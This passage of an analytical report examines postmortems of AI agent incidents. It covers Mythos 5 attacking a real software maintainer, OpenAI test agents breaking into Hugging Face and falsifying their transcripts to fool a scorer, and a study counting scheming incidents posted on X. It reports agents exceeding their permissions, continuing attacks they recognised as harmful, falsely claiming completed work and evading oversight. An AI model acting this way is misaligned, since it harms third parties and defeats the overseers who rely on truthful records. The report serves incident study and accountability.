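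Järviniemi and colleagues found the same gap between answers and actions in six of the seven models they replayed, though it was smaller in the others. But when they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw clear evidence of the gap in just three models, all from Anthropic. This gives anyone working from public records another reason to distrust an agent's account of itself. PocketOS's founder questioned his agent after the event and got a list of broken rules, but Mythos 5 could state the right rule when asked and still break it when it returned to the task.

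The written reasoning was not much more reliable. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for a coding assistant, although human programmers write these files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument like this, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model. All 15 favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to continue, so the researchers describe the behaviour as "motivated reasoning".

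A more mundane explanation for such one-sided errors is that most hacking exercises are staged, so a model trained on many of them could come to expect that everything it encounters is staged. That would explain the model's bad arguments, but not why it continued attacks that it said, when asked, would harm a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues leave the question open because deciding between the explanations would probably require knowing how Anthropic trained the model.

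### When newer models suspect a test

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the incident was a one-off. In each exercise, an agent had already failed several times and could turn to an outsider's software instead. They measured how often each of eight models went as far as trying to deliver malicious code.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
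|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
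| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

A rate of 0.3% requires roughly 300 runs, so the researchers must have run each scenario several times. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because something blocked it, so it might do worse where an attack is easier.

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 look far safer here, but they also wrote much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement is real.

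The difference could be large. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a newer model attacks in 1% of all runs, but suspects a test in 90% of them and never attacks when it does. Its attack rate in the remaining runs is then 10%, which might be the better estimate of how often it would attack in ordinary use. That estimate is still rough, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and the scenarios that arouse no suspicion may differ in other ways.

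Another kind of suspicion distorts the rates in the opposite direction. A model that believes its tool results are made up may attack more readily because it thinks nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated this belief in 89% of its runs, so its 32% may be too high as a guide to its behaviour on the real internet. The researchers left it out of the replay results for this reason, but they still recommend treating misconduct in a simulation as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had called its targets simulated when they were real people.

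### Interests on both sides

A third-party postmortem would come from someone who neither ran the system nor was harmed by it. AISI is outside Anthropic, but its report doesn't qualify because AISI ran the test and connected the agents to the internet. Its October report concentrates on the model's alignment and leaves the institute's own security to other publications, which directs attention to Anthropic's part of the failure. *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, published in *Obsolete*, asks why AISI was running such a test without better live monitoring four days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. It also praises the institute for publishing 35 pages within a week and for raising some of these questions itself. AISI also depends on the companies, since it gets their models through voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI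 safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026).

Anthropic acknowledged that the failures "speak to wider issues with the model's conduct in evaluation settings", according to The Indian Express. It also said that the safeguards AISI had switched off would have flagged the behaviour. This is likely, as the attack was blatant. But the safeguards Kumari describes belong to Anthropic's general-release models, while Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners. After an earlier incident of its own involving Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that a different check, a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the model's actions because its false reasoning made them look justified. Both statements can be true, since they concern different incidents and safeguards, but outsiders cannot test either one.

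The two October analyses are also not independent confirmations. Kumari goes too far in calling them a joint review, but the teams worked closely together and shared their findings. Only a few people in each organisation saw the unredacted transcripts. Readers get short excerpts, which Järviniemi and colleagues say they selected for clarity. The maintainer's name and the project are removed, so nobody else can look up what the agent posted. Repeating the replays would require access to Mythos 5 without its safeguards. AISI has given the transcripts to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, for an independent review. OpenAI also accepted this kind of scrutiny after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

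Anthropic still decides which events become postmortems. It published far more than Amazon did about Kiro, but wrote in a 2025 postmortem that it does not usually share this much detail about its infrastructure. The dropped-word problem of December 2024 appears in that postmortem only because its workaround later caused trouble. If the workaround had stayed in place, outsiders might never have read about the problem.

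Anthropic may also not know of every incident. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions three others, disclosed on July 30, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were meant to have no internet access. According to Obsolete, the company found them in a review of its evaluations. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to transcripts from outside the period of those incidents, which could reveal more. iTnews reported that AISI has searched about 40,000 of its own past transcripts. Calculating an incident rate requires a total like this, which public databases lack. However, the rate would be only as reliable as the search, and the transcripts come from tests, not customers' use.

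## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face: several accounts of one event

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets. They took credentials and some private data before Hugging Face shut them out. Hugging Face, OpenAI, a team of outside investigators and an unconnected startup have all published accounts, and journalists have reported on warnings inside OpenAI. The AI incident laws that did not cover the Kiro outage would not have made any of this public either, so all of these accounts were published voluntarily.

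### From an unknown attacker to a named developer

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, was the first account. Drawing on more than 17,000 recorded events, it described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had carried out from start to finish. The company did not know which model was involved, but suggested either a commercial model whose restrictions someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable one without restrictions. Both suggestions assumed that someone had sent the agents. The company also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. A database editor who recorded the event that week would reasonably have classified it as a cyberattack, although no attacker was involved.

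OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, explains how the two companies made the connection. On July 19, an alert led OpenAI staff to unusual activity in the company's research systems. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, and its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

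On July 21, OpenAI (2026) attributed the intrusion to its own models. It named GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and "an even more capable pre-release model", both with reduced safeguards for the test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) repeated that description the same day. A week later, OpenAI corrected the description, saying the second model was an internal research prototype it had never meant to release. It also disclosed that agents had entered four accounts on other services with credentials they had found exposed online.

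By then Hugging Face had published a technical postmortem. It covered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to Lego's *Why the trace, why now?* (2026), a post on a software vendor's blog. In August, at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI described an attack by the agents on its own infrastructure. SC Media reported that OpenAI was using AI to search more than 7 billion logs.

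OpenAI published a 37-page report on August 26. The same day, METR published the 91-page *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. The METR report concentrates on what the agents did and wrote. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The research prototype powered about 95% of the attacking agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

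OpenAI's report is better on what the agents reached and what its own staff had noticed. The agents ran commands on 41 production workers, the units that process datasets for Hugging Face, and downloaded four private code repositories. The warning signs began well before that:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet without permission.
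- On June 27, an alert led responders to another such board in a run of the same hacking test. The staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on July 7.
- On July 8, agents reached the internet again.

OpenAI wrote in its July 21 announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the July 19 alert, but the alert came six days after Hugging Face ended the intrusion and three days after Hugging Face told the public. In its August report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. OpenAI's responders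 had found a message board on June 27, but the information had apparently not reached those leaders.

### What outsiders found without OpenAI's help

Parse, a California startup that converts websites into data for software developers, initially suspected that OpenAI's agents had used its service. They had not, but while searching public links, its engineers found nearly a million shortened web links that the agents had created between July 9 and 13, with pieces of information encoded in the addresses, according to DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector*, a copy of a New York Times story. From about 900,000 of these links, Parse and other researchers reconstructed roughly 60,000 programs and messages, according to *I sistemi OpenAi hanno cercato aggirare il 'non sono un robot'* (2026), a report by the Italian news agency AGI. They published the results on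 September 25.

Parse did not need permission for this, and OpenAI had no right to redact the result. Hugging Face confirmed that the reconstructed activity matched what it had observed. OpenAI said it had not yet reviewed the report but that the activity was consistent with what it was already investigating.

The links contain the programs the agents wrote, but not what happened when the programs ran. For example, Parse found that agents had tried to search and download private messages from Hugging Face's Slack, the chat service its employees use, but could not tell whether they succeeded. OpenAI's August report lists Hugging Face's "enterprise messaging platform" among the services the research prototype accessed. Together, the accounts suggest that an agent got into Slack, but not that it copied any messages.

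Some of the news reports collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* cover what OpenAI knew beforehand. According to The New York Times, two employees emailed top executives months before the incident with concerns about the security of OpenAI's newest models, and the executives ignored them. The Washington Post reports that OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice what the agents had begun doing in the spring. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that an internal team saw some of it around May 26, unless the team did not understand what it was seeing or did not pass it on.

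The New York Times, which discloses in its coverage that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, is one of the few sources on the emails. The lawsuit is no reason to dismiss its reporting. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

### Stolen answers or clues about the scorer

ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To pass, an agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, from the program it attacks. Some tasks turned out to be impossible because exploiting the specified flaw does not give access to the flag. An agent stuck on such a task could cheat by looking for a solution elsewhere or by learning how to fool the scorer, the software that marks the test.

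On July 16, Hugging Face gave no motive for the break-in. On July 21, OpenAI wrote that the agents had broken in to get test solutions and that "all evidence" pointed to a narrow focus on solving the test. Its August report still describes them as looking for solutions online. METR concluded on the day of that report that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

METR argues that the agents hardly needed stolen answers. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by a shortcut. They hoped to find details of this check in Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. iTnews'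 *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that OpenAI called the episode a failed metagame, since the effort gained the agents nothing.

The evidence for this motive comes from the agents' written reasoning. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, on the morning of July 11, and label each agent with every motive it expressed, so one agent could have several.

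| Motive expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to assign each agent one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check the labels and considers the two motives hard to tell apart. A record of another attempt can contain both a solution and clues to how the scorer judged it. The first search for Hugging Face credentials began when an agent noticed a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test.

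METR's account is probably closer to the truth for most agents, but OpenAI's seems accurate for a substantial minority. OpenAI had received METR's drafts before either report appeared, so it had the information. Its own report also mentions that models tried to hide their cheating from the evaluator.

The difference matters for prevention. Keeping solutions out of the agents' reach would remove much of the temptation if they wanted answers, but if they wanted to deceive the scorer, they would have had the same reason to break in even if Hugging Face had hosted no solutions. Telling the agents at the outset that only the flag counts, and seeing whether they still attack, could help to decide between the explanations. METR could not run this experiment because it had no access to the research prototype, which also ruled out replays like those of Mythos 5 for most of the agents involved.

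Both reports attribute the cheating to impossible tasks, but they differ on how common such tasks are. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI's count may be too low because its scorer accepted any correct flag, so a few agents may have "solved" impossible tasks by cheating. The estimate by ExploitGym's creators may also be too high.

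### Six days on OpenAI's premises

Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated on site for six days over three visits. Their report is much closer to a third-party postmortem than the UK AISI's account of its own test, but the terms of the investigation limited what they could find and publish.

| Term | Consequence |
|---|---|
| OpenAI set the dates in scope, June 26 to July 13 | The report does not examine the message boards of May or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems |
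| The parties agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour and its context | Safeguards, the extent of the security damage and OpenAI's response are left out |
| OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms | Some figures and details of the model's training are missing |
| OpenAI allowed thirty excerpts of raw reasoning | METR's private version had more than 100, and the published one paraphrases many of them |
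| The investigators could not query the main model | They could read what it had done, but not test why |
| OpenAI retrieved the data | The investigators had to ask for what they wanted to see |
| METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 | The analysis ran mostly on a model involved in the attack |

OpenAI chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to the internal service that day, and July 13 because it was the day of the last significant attack on Hugging Face. But Redwood Research notes that the improvised message boards began in May and that the attack on OpenAI's infrastructure continued after July 13. The agents' most serious actions against OpenAI itself therefore fall outside METR's report.

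METR also discloses that its work depends on good relations with AI companies and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. It writes in a footnote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its substantive claims. OpenAI's comments led to changes in emphasis and tone, and readers cannot tell which sentences were softened.

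This is a real weakness, but the report does not seem to favour OpenAI. It describes agents that recognised the attack as out of scope and carried on. It mentions only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. According to a statement at the top, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

The number of days mattered more than the redactions. OpenAI had planned a single visit, and the findings changed each time the team returned:

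1. *July 29 to 31.* OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and later some 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team also received the full message board, late on the last day. It wrote that it could not draw confident conclusions.
2. *August 5 and 6.* The team drew 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack. It could find the authors of only three of the 15 among its transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.
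3. *August 15 and 16.* OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had, using a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the team traced 99 to an agent in its set. It also discovered that agents had falsified some of the transcripts.

A report published after the first visit would have missed the falsification and most of the attack. The team had asked for broader data on August 3, but OpenAI preferred to go ahead with the existing set because collecting more would take time. OpenAI changed its mind after the team showed how much was missing.

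Three people had nearly complete data, but reading all of it would have taken them far more than six days. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It described one agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent had disguised the change as harmless. It also overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

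METR says it cannot rule out deliberate deception by the analysing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because that model had also taken part in the attack. It saw no specific instance of this. Error seems the bigger risk, particularly for the motives in the table above. Hugging Face also used AI for its analysis. It first tried commercial models, but they refused to process the attack data because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers.

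### Transcripts that the agents had falsified

Investigators usually treat the transcript as the best evidence of what an agent did. METR found false entries in at least 96 of its roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". The agents had learned to falsify the log so that the scorer they assumed was reading it would take a shortcut for an honest solution.

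All the falsifications METR found were small tests and easy to recognise. The 96 are a minimum because the automated search missed several cases that the team found in other ways. Using made-up detection rates as an illustration, the true number would be 120 (9%) if the search caught four out of five cases, and 192 (15%) if it caught only half. Skilled falsification might leave no trace in the transcript, but METR argues that it would then have expected to see some attempts of intermediate quality, and it found none.

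OpenAI's report appears to contradict this finding. OpenAI acknowledges that models tried to tamper with their records, but says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR writes that the false results appear in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, and that a scorer reading transcripts would probably have used ones like these. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different log, or if OpenAI was describing other attempts. Neither report resolves this, and METR had not seen OpenAI's text before publication.

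A false entry can mislead an investigator about which command ran as well as what it returned. The agents' written reasoning often revealed the falsification, because they openly discussed how to alter the record. METR searched for agents that manipulated their own reasoning and found none. Reasoning can be a poor guide to why a model acted, but here it was a better guide to what the agents were doing than some of the recorded results.

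The message board is also an imperfect record, because any agent could post under another's name. After a mix-up on July 13, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the time OpenAI copied the board on July 20, agents had administrator access to the service that hosted it and could have deleted entries. METR found attempts to delete messages but no successful ones, and considers significant changes unlikely. The times in METR's charts are estimates, because the transcripts did not record when each action happened. METR inferred the times from moments when an agent had seen a clock, and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

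An investigator's best protection is a record that the agent could not write to. Here, those records included Hugging Face's server logs and the shortened links that Parse found, which were stored with outside companies. For the bicycle parts wholesaler, a transcript might show that the invoice agent had searched for duplicates and found none. The bank statement would still show the 40 duplicate payments, and the accounting software's log could show whether the search ran. An invoice agent has less reason to falsify its record than an agent that expects a scorer to read it. The risk of falsification is probably highest in tests and audits, where researchers rely on transcripts the most.

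### Questions about the root cause

METR had set out what an outside investigation should ask in a blog post on July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. Six of the seven agreed questions resemble ones from that post. OpenAI requested the seventh, which asks whether the nature of the test contributed to the behaviour. That question is legitimate, and the answer was yes, but it also directs attention to the benchmark, which OpenAI presumably found more comfortable than its own training methods. The agreement left out three topics from METR's proposal:

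- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training and how developers could correct it

DT Next reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged other targets, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's website and an online forum in Germany where agents left messages for one another. OpenAI expects to take months to review the remaining cases and notify those affected. On July 28, it said it had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face attack, which may still be correct.

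In its August report, OpenAI also reviewed the training runs that produced the research prototype and found that the model had increasingly probed its surroundings for unintended routes. In one example, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, which the interface did not allow. The agent took full control of its test computer to set the timestamp, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI believes the model learned to use improvised message boards by generalising from training with an official collaboration tool.

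This is a plausible root cause, and OpenAI had little to gain by inventing it. But the evidence is a few charts and examples that the company selected, and nobody outside OpenAI has checked them. OpenAI also redacted some of what METR wrote about how the prototype was trained. To test the explanation, an investigator would need versions of the model saved at several points in its training. If OpenAI is right, later versions should attack outside systems more often than earlier ones under identical conditions.

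OpenAI's reassurances about prevention are equally hard to check. It says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also says preliminary experiments show that the instructions it gives its coding product can make such attacks over 100 times less likely. METR thinks the safeguards OpenAI had switched off would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but its agreement did not cover assessing those safeguards. OpenAI's security consultants, including CrowdStrike, worked with its lawyers, and the public knows their conclusions mainly through OpenAI's own report.

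### Two database entries

Incident 1604 in the AI Incident Database groups accounts of the event under one ID, as the editors' rules require. On November 24, 2026, it had twelve reports attached, including Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI's July announcement and Parse's reconstruction. It apparently did not include METR's report, OpenAI's 37-page report or Hugging Face's technical postmortem, which are the three most detailed accounts by people with access to internal records.

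The description therefore still gives the July account. It states that the models allegedly "accessed test solutions" and does not mention the scorer. The allegation may be partly right, since OpenAI's August report confirms that agents downloaded private files from CyberGym, a similar benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. But the allegation also suggests a motive that METR's evidence makes doubtful. The entry still lists an "unidentified pre-release OpenAI model", four months after OpenAI corrected that phrase.

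The entry lists OpenAI and Hugging Face as the harmed parties. It omits the customer of the cloud provider Modal whose application the agents took over, although the attached Reuters article is about that customer. The entry's editor, Daniel Atherton, gives a more up-to-date account in his notes, with a dated sequence that runs to Parse's report, and points out that some of the attempted actions are unconfirmed. Researchers will see these notes if they read the page, but a search by company or implicated system will give them the older version.

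The machine-written summary in the OECD monitor's entry *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* contradicts itself. It reports unauthorised access and breaches at Hugging Face and Modal, then adds that no agents left OpenAI's network. The article it summarised may have meant that the models themselves kept running on OpenAI's computers, which would be compatible with a breach elsewhere. The summary's wording would lead a reader to doubt that the intrusion happened.

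The entry classifies the event as a hazard, citing no sign of realized harm, yet it lists economic and reputational harm among the harm types. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines and replace credentials, and the agents had taken private data. The OECD's definition of an incident includes harm to property, so there is a strong case for classifying the event as one. The monitor tends to split long-running stories, so it may hold other entries on the same event with a different label. Even so, a search limited to incidents would miss this entry, which describes one of the best-documented cases of AI agents breaking into another company.

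## Incidents posted by users on X: counting failures over time

Several organisations investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, but when an agent deletes one developer's files or lies about having tested code, the only public trace is usually that developer's post, often with a screenshot. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, gathers such posts from X with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) found 698 incidents in posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026, and the monthly count rose almost fivefold over that time.

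They study scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, in which the AI system hides what it is doing while it pursues something its user or developer did not want. They also count "scheming-related" behaviour that meets only half the definition, such as an agent openly ignoring an order to stop.

The researchers set aside the news-based databases partly because journalists prefer stories with novelty, emotion or measurable damage, and so are less likely to cover an agent that quietly edits a configuration file. Entries can also take weeks or months to appear, while a government trying to stop a dangerous agent might need to know within hours. The AI Incident Database held only a small fraction of the incidents the researchers found. Laboratory tests also have weaknesses, since a model may detect that it is being tested, and the people designing the tests may build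 scenarios that invite misbehaviour.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The count comes from four steps:

1. *Collection.* Software searched X for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehaviour ("bypass", "lie") or alarm ("yikes"), and included an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. It found 3,391,950.
2. *Screening.* A cheap language model threw out posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep borderline ones. This left 183,420.
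3. *Scoring.* Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post with its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
4. *Deduplication.* Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

Many of the 183,420 posts that the paper's abstract calls "transcripts" were probably not transcripts, since an image can show anything and fewer than one post in 200 passed the scoring.

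A score of 5 requires clear evidence, in a transcript or screenshot, of behaviour that looks misaligned or covert, and a scheming-related explanation must be more plausible than an innocent one. The evidence may still be partial, the behaviour minor or the post somewhat doubtful. The scoring model had instructions to choose the lower score when uncertain and to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. The bicycle parts wholesaler's double payment would therefore have scored about 1, even if the bookkeeper had posted the agent's whole log. The study counts only agents that seem to disobey or deceive, so it leaves out other failures.

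The incident count depends heavily on the threshold, because 516 of the 698 incidents (74%) scored exactly 5. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. With a threshold of 6, the study would have reported 182 incidents.

To check the labels, two experts scored 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance, 1 is perfect agreement, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Nine language models then scored the same posts three times each. Opus 4.6 came closest to the experts' consensus, at 0.77, so the researchers used it. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a similar pilot with two experts and eight models.

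The 0.77 is slightly inflated. The researchers picked the best of nine models on the same posts they used to measure it, and the average of two people's scores is less noisy than one person's, so it is easier to match. More importantly, they chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, whereas relevant posts are rare in the real stream. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to just one in 500 of the irrelevant posts, it would have let through about 365 of them, or 41% of the 895. Fifty-two posts are too few to detect an error rate that low. Checking a random sample of the 895 by hand would directly estimate the share wrongly included.

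Deduplication has errors too. Software grouped posts with similar summaries, then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. Every group with three or more posts was then reviewed. The paper describes this review as manual, but its software list includes Claude Opus 4.6 for the task. The largest group contained 112 posts about the deletion of Summer Yue's emails, which were correctly counted as one incident.

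The paper counts five posts about Replit as five incidents. By its own descriptions, two concern the deletion of one production database, two concern one wiped codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of several agents' failures. The database deletion appears to be Jason Lemkin's, which happened in July 2025, three months before the study period began. These errors probably change the total only slightly, but the last one shows that the study dates incidents by when people post about them.

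### What the posts show

The most common deception was falsely claiming to have done work, such as saving files, running tests or fixing bugs. Other agents ignored orders to stop, wrote an approval in the user's name, gave themselves wider permissions, or found another way to delete files after a safeguard blocked their first attempt. One agent in a planning-only mode reportedly started a second agent that could make changes. Some models also mistook an ordinary conversation for a test, the reverse of Mythos 5's apparent error. The researchers found no models that deliberately underperformed or faked good behaviour during training, which they attribute to these concepts applying only to tests and training.

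Most of the harm was minor or easy to undo. In the highest-scoring incident, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. This incident is better documented than most posts on X because Shambaugh wrote a separate account of the incident and the agent's owner published its instructions, which had not asked for anything like this.

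A genuine screenshot shows that a model produced a certain text, but not what the user wrote earlier, what standing instructions the model had, or whether the action described took place. People can also forge screenshots. A shared link is stronger evidence because the AI company hosts the conversation and the user cannot alter it, but these links come from chatbots. For an agent working in a programmer's command line, users often have only a screenshot to post.

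The evidence for several incidents also comes partly from what the agent admitted afterwards. One agent said it had faked a repair "so you'd stop being angry". Like the confession at PocketOS, this admission is weaker evidence than a screenshot of the command the agent ran.

The most damaging cases are the weakest evidence of scheming. Google's coding agent Antigravity, told to clear a cache, erased a user's entire D: drive, including years of photographs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the deletions may be better explained by poor understanding of instructions than by a hidden goal. That is hard to reconcile with their threshold, which requires the innocent explanation to be less plausible than scheming.

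The collection also includes news stories shared on X. Two of the paper's examples of harm, the Kiro outage and a lawsuit reported by Reuters, come from news stories rather than from users' own records of an agent at work. The paper describes the Kiro outage as a 13-hour outage of "AWS infrastructure", although the tool that failed was Cost Explorer.

X users lean towards technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, so the results probably overrepresent coding agents and underrepresent uses in hospitals, schools and government. Many employees may not post their employer's logs, and the search terms listed in the paper are all English. The researchers conclude that the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count, but that only the AI companies' internal data could show by how much.

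### Taking the fivefold rise apart

The study counted 65 incidents in its first 32 days and 319 in its last 32, an increase by a factor of 4.9, which is far too large to be chance. To check whether people were simply talking more about the subject, the study also counted the posts that passed the screening. These rose from 31,159 to 53,449, a factor of 1.7, while general complaints about AI rose by a factor of about 1.3.

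Growth in a recorded count can be split into the same three factors as the count itself:

4.9 = growth in use × change in failure rate × change in the chance of being recorded

If the growth in discussion, 1.7, stands in for the last factor, dividing by it leaves about 2.9 for the other two together. How much of that is a change in the agents depends entirely on how fast people's use of them grew:

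| If use of agents grew | the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | almost doubled |
| 2 times | rose by about 45% |
| 2.9 times | stayed the same |
| 4 times | fell by about 28% |

The paper has no figures on how much people used agents. It lists many agentic products that companies launched during those months, including OpenClaw, a free framework for running personal agents, so rapid growth in use is plausible.

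The 2.9 is uncertain because the amount of discussion is a poor measure of the chance that an incident is recorded. People who use agents more also have more to talk about. If greater use explains the whole 1.7-fold rise in discussion, users were no more inclined to post than before, and changes in use and failure rate must account for the full 4.9-fold rise in recorded incidents. But the chance of being recorded may have risen by more than 1.7 times if users learned to attach the log when they complained. The share of screened posts that scored 5 or more rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, which could mean worse behaviour or better evidence.

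The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the daily counts and estimated growth of 47% a month, or about 27% after adjusting for the volume of discussion and complaints. The adjustment cannot account for growth in use because the model has no data on it. They acknowledge in the discussion section that wider adoption or changed reporting habits could explain the rise, but in the abstract they less carefully call it an increase in "real-world incidents".

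### Estimating harm and use separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating the two quantities separately, with methods borrowed from epidemiology. An analyst first writes a question that specifies a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe. For coding agents, the question might be: among coding sessions (subject) in which an agent can delete files (opportunity), in how many per quarter (timeframe) does it delete something the user wanted to keep (risk event)? The analyst then knows in advance what to count in the numerator and the denominator.

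The analyst then estimates the number of events and the number of opportunities in two periods, using the best evidence available:

- *Tier 1.* An authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports, gives the number directly.
- *Tier 2.* The analyst combines partial sources, such as surveys and company statistics.
- *Tier 3.* Experts give a plausible range.
- *Tier 4.* The analyst abstains, because the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree.

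At Tier 2, incident databases give only a lower bound on the true harm. If harm grows faster than exposure, each use has become more dangerous. The label "mitigating" means that each use is becoming safer while use expands, though total harm may still be growing. Each estimate has an uncertainty factor, and software draws thousands of possible values to calculate how often each label results.

In the researchers' example of chatbots and self-harm, exposure tripled while estimated harm rose 1.7 times, so the label was "mitigating". That label came up in 58.6% of the draws, while 31.6% were unclassifiable and 9.8% showed rising risk per conversation. Even with OpenAI's published figures on its own users, the conclusion is only somewhat more likely than not.

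In the same example, the AI Incident Database's 12 records for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, because two of them summarise patterns across whole platforms. The two records for 2024 represented one conversation each. From 2024 to 2025, the problem grew sixfold if measured by records, at least 5,000-fold by the harms described in them, or 1.7-fold by estimated harms. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) likewise summarises the think tank's own monitoring, covering more than 300 incidents from July 2026 in a single database entry.

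Mengesha and colleagues abstained on cyberattacks and deepfake scams because attackers do not report their attempts and failed attacks mostly go unrecorded. Abstaining would probably be necessary for the rise in incidents posted on X too, because posting habits may have changed quickly over those five months, when agents were new to many users. No public source gives the number of agent sessions either. Vendors could count the sessions and search their logs for deletions that users reversed or complained about, which would answer the example question at Tier 1 or close to it.

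### Attention and routine

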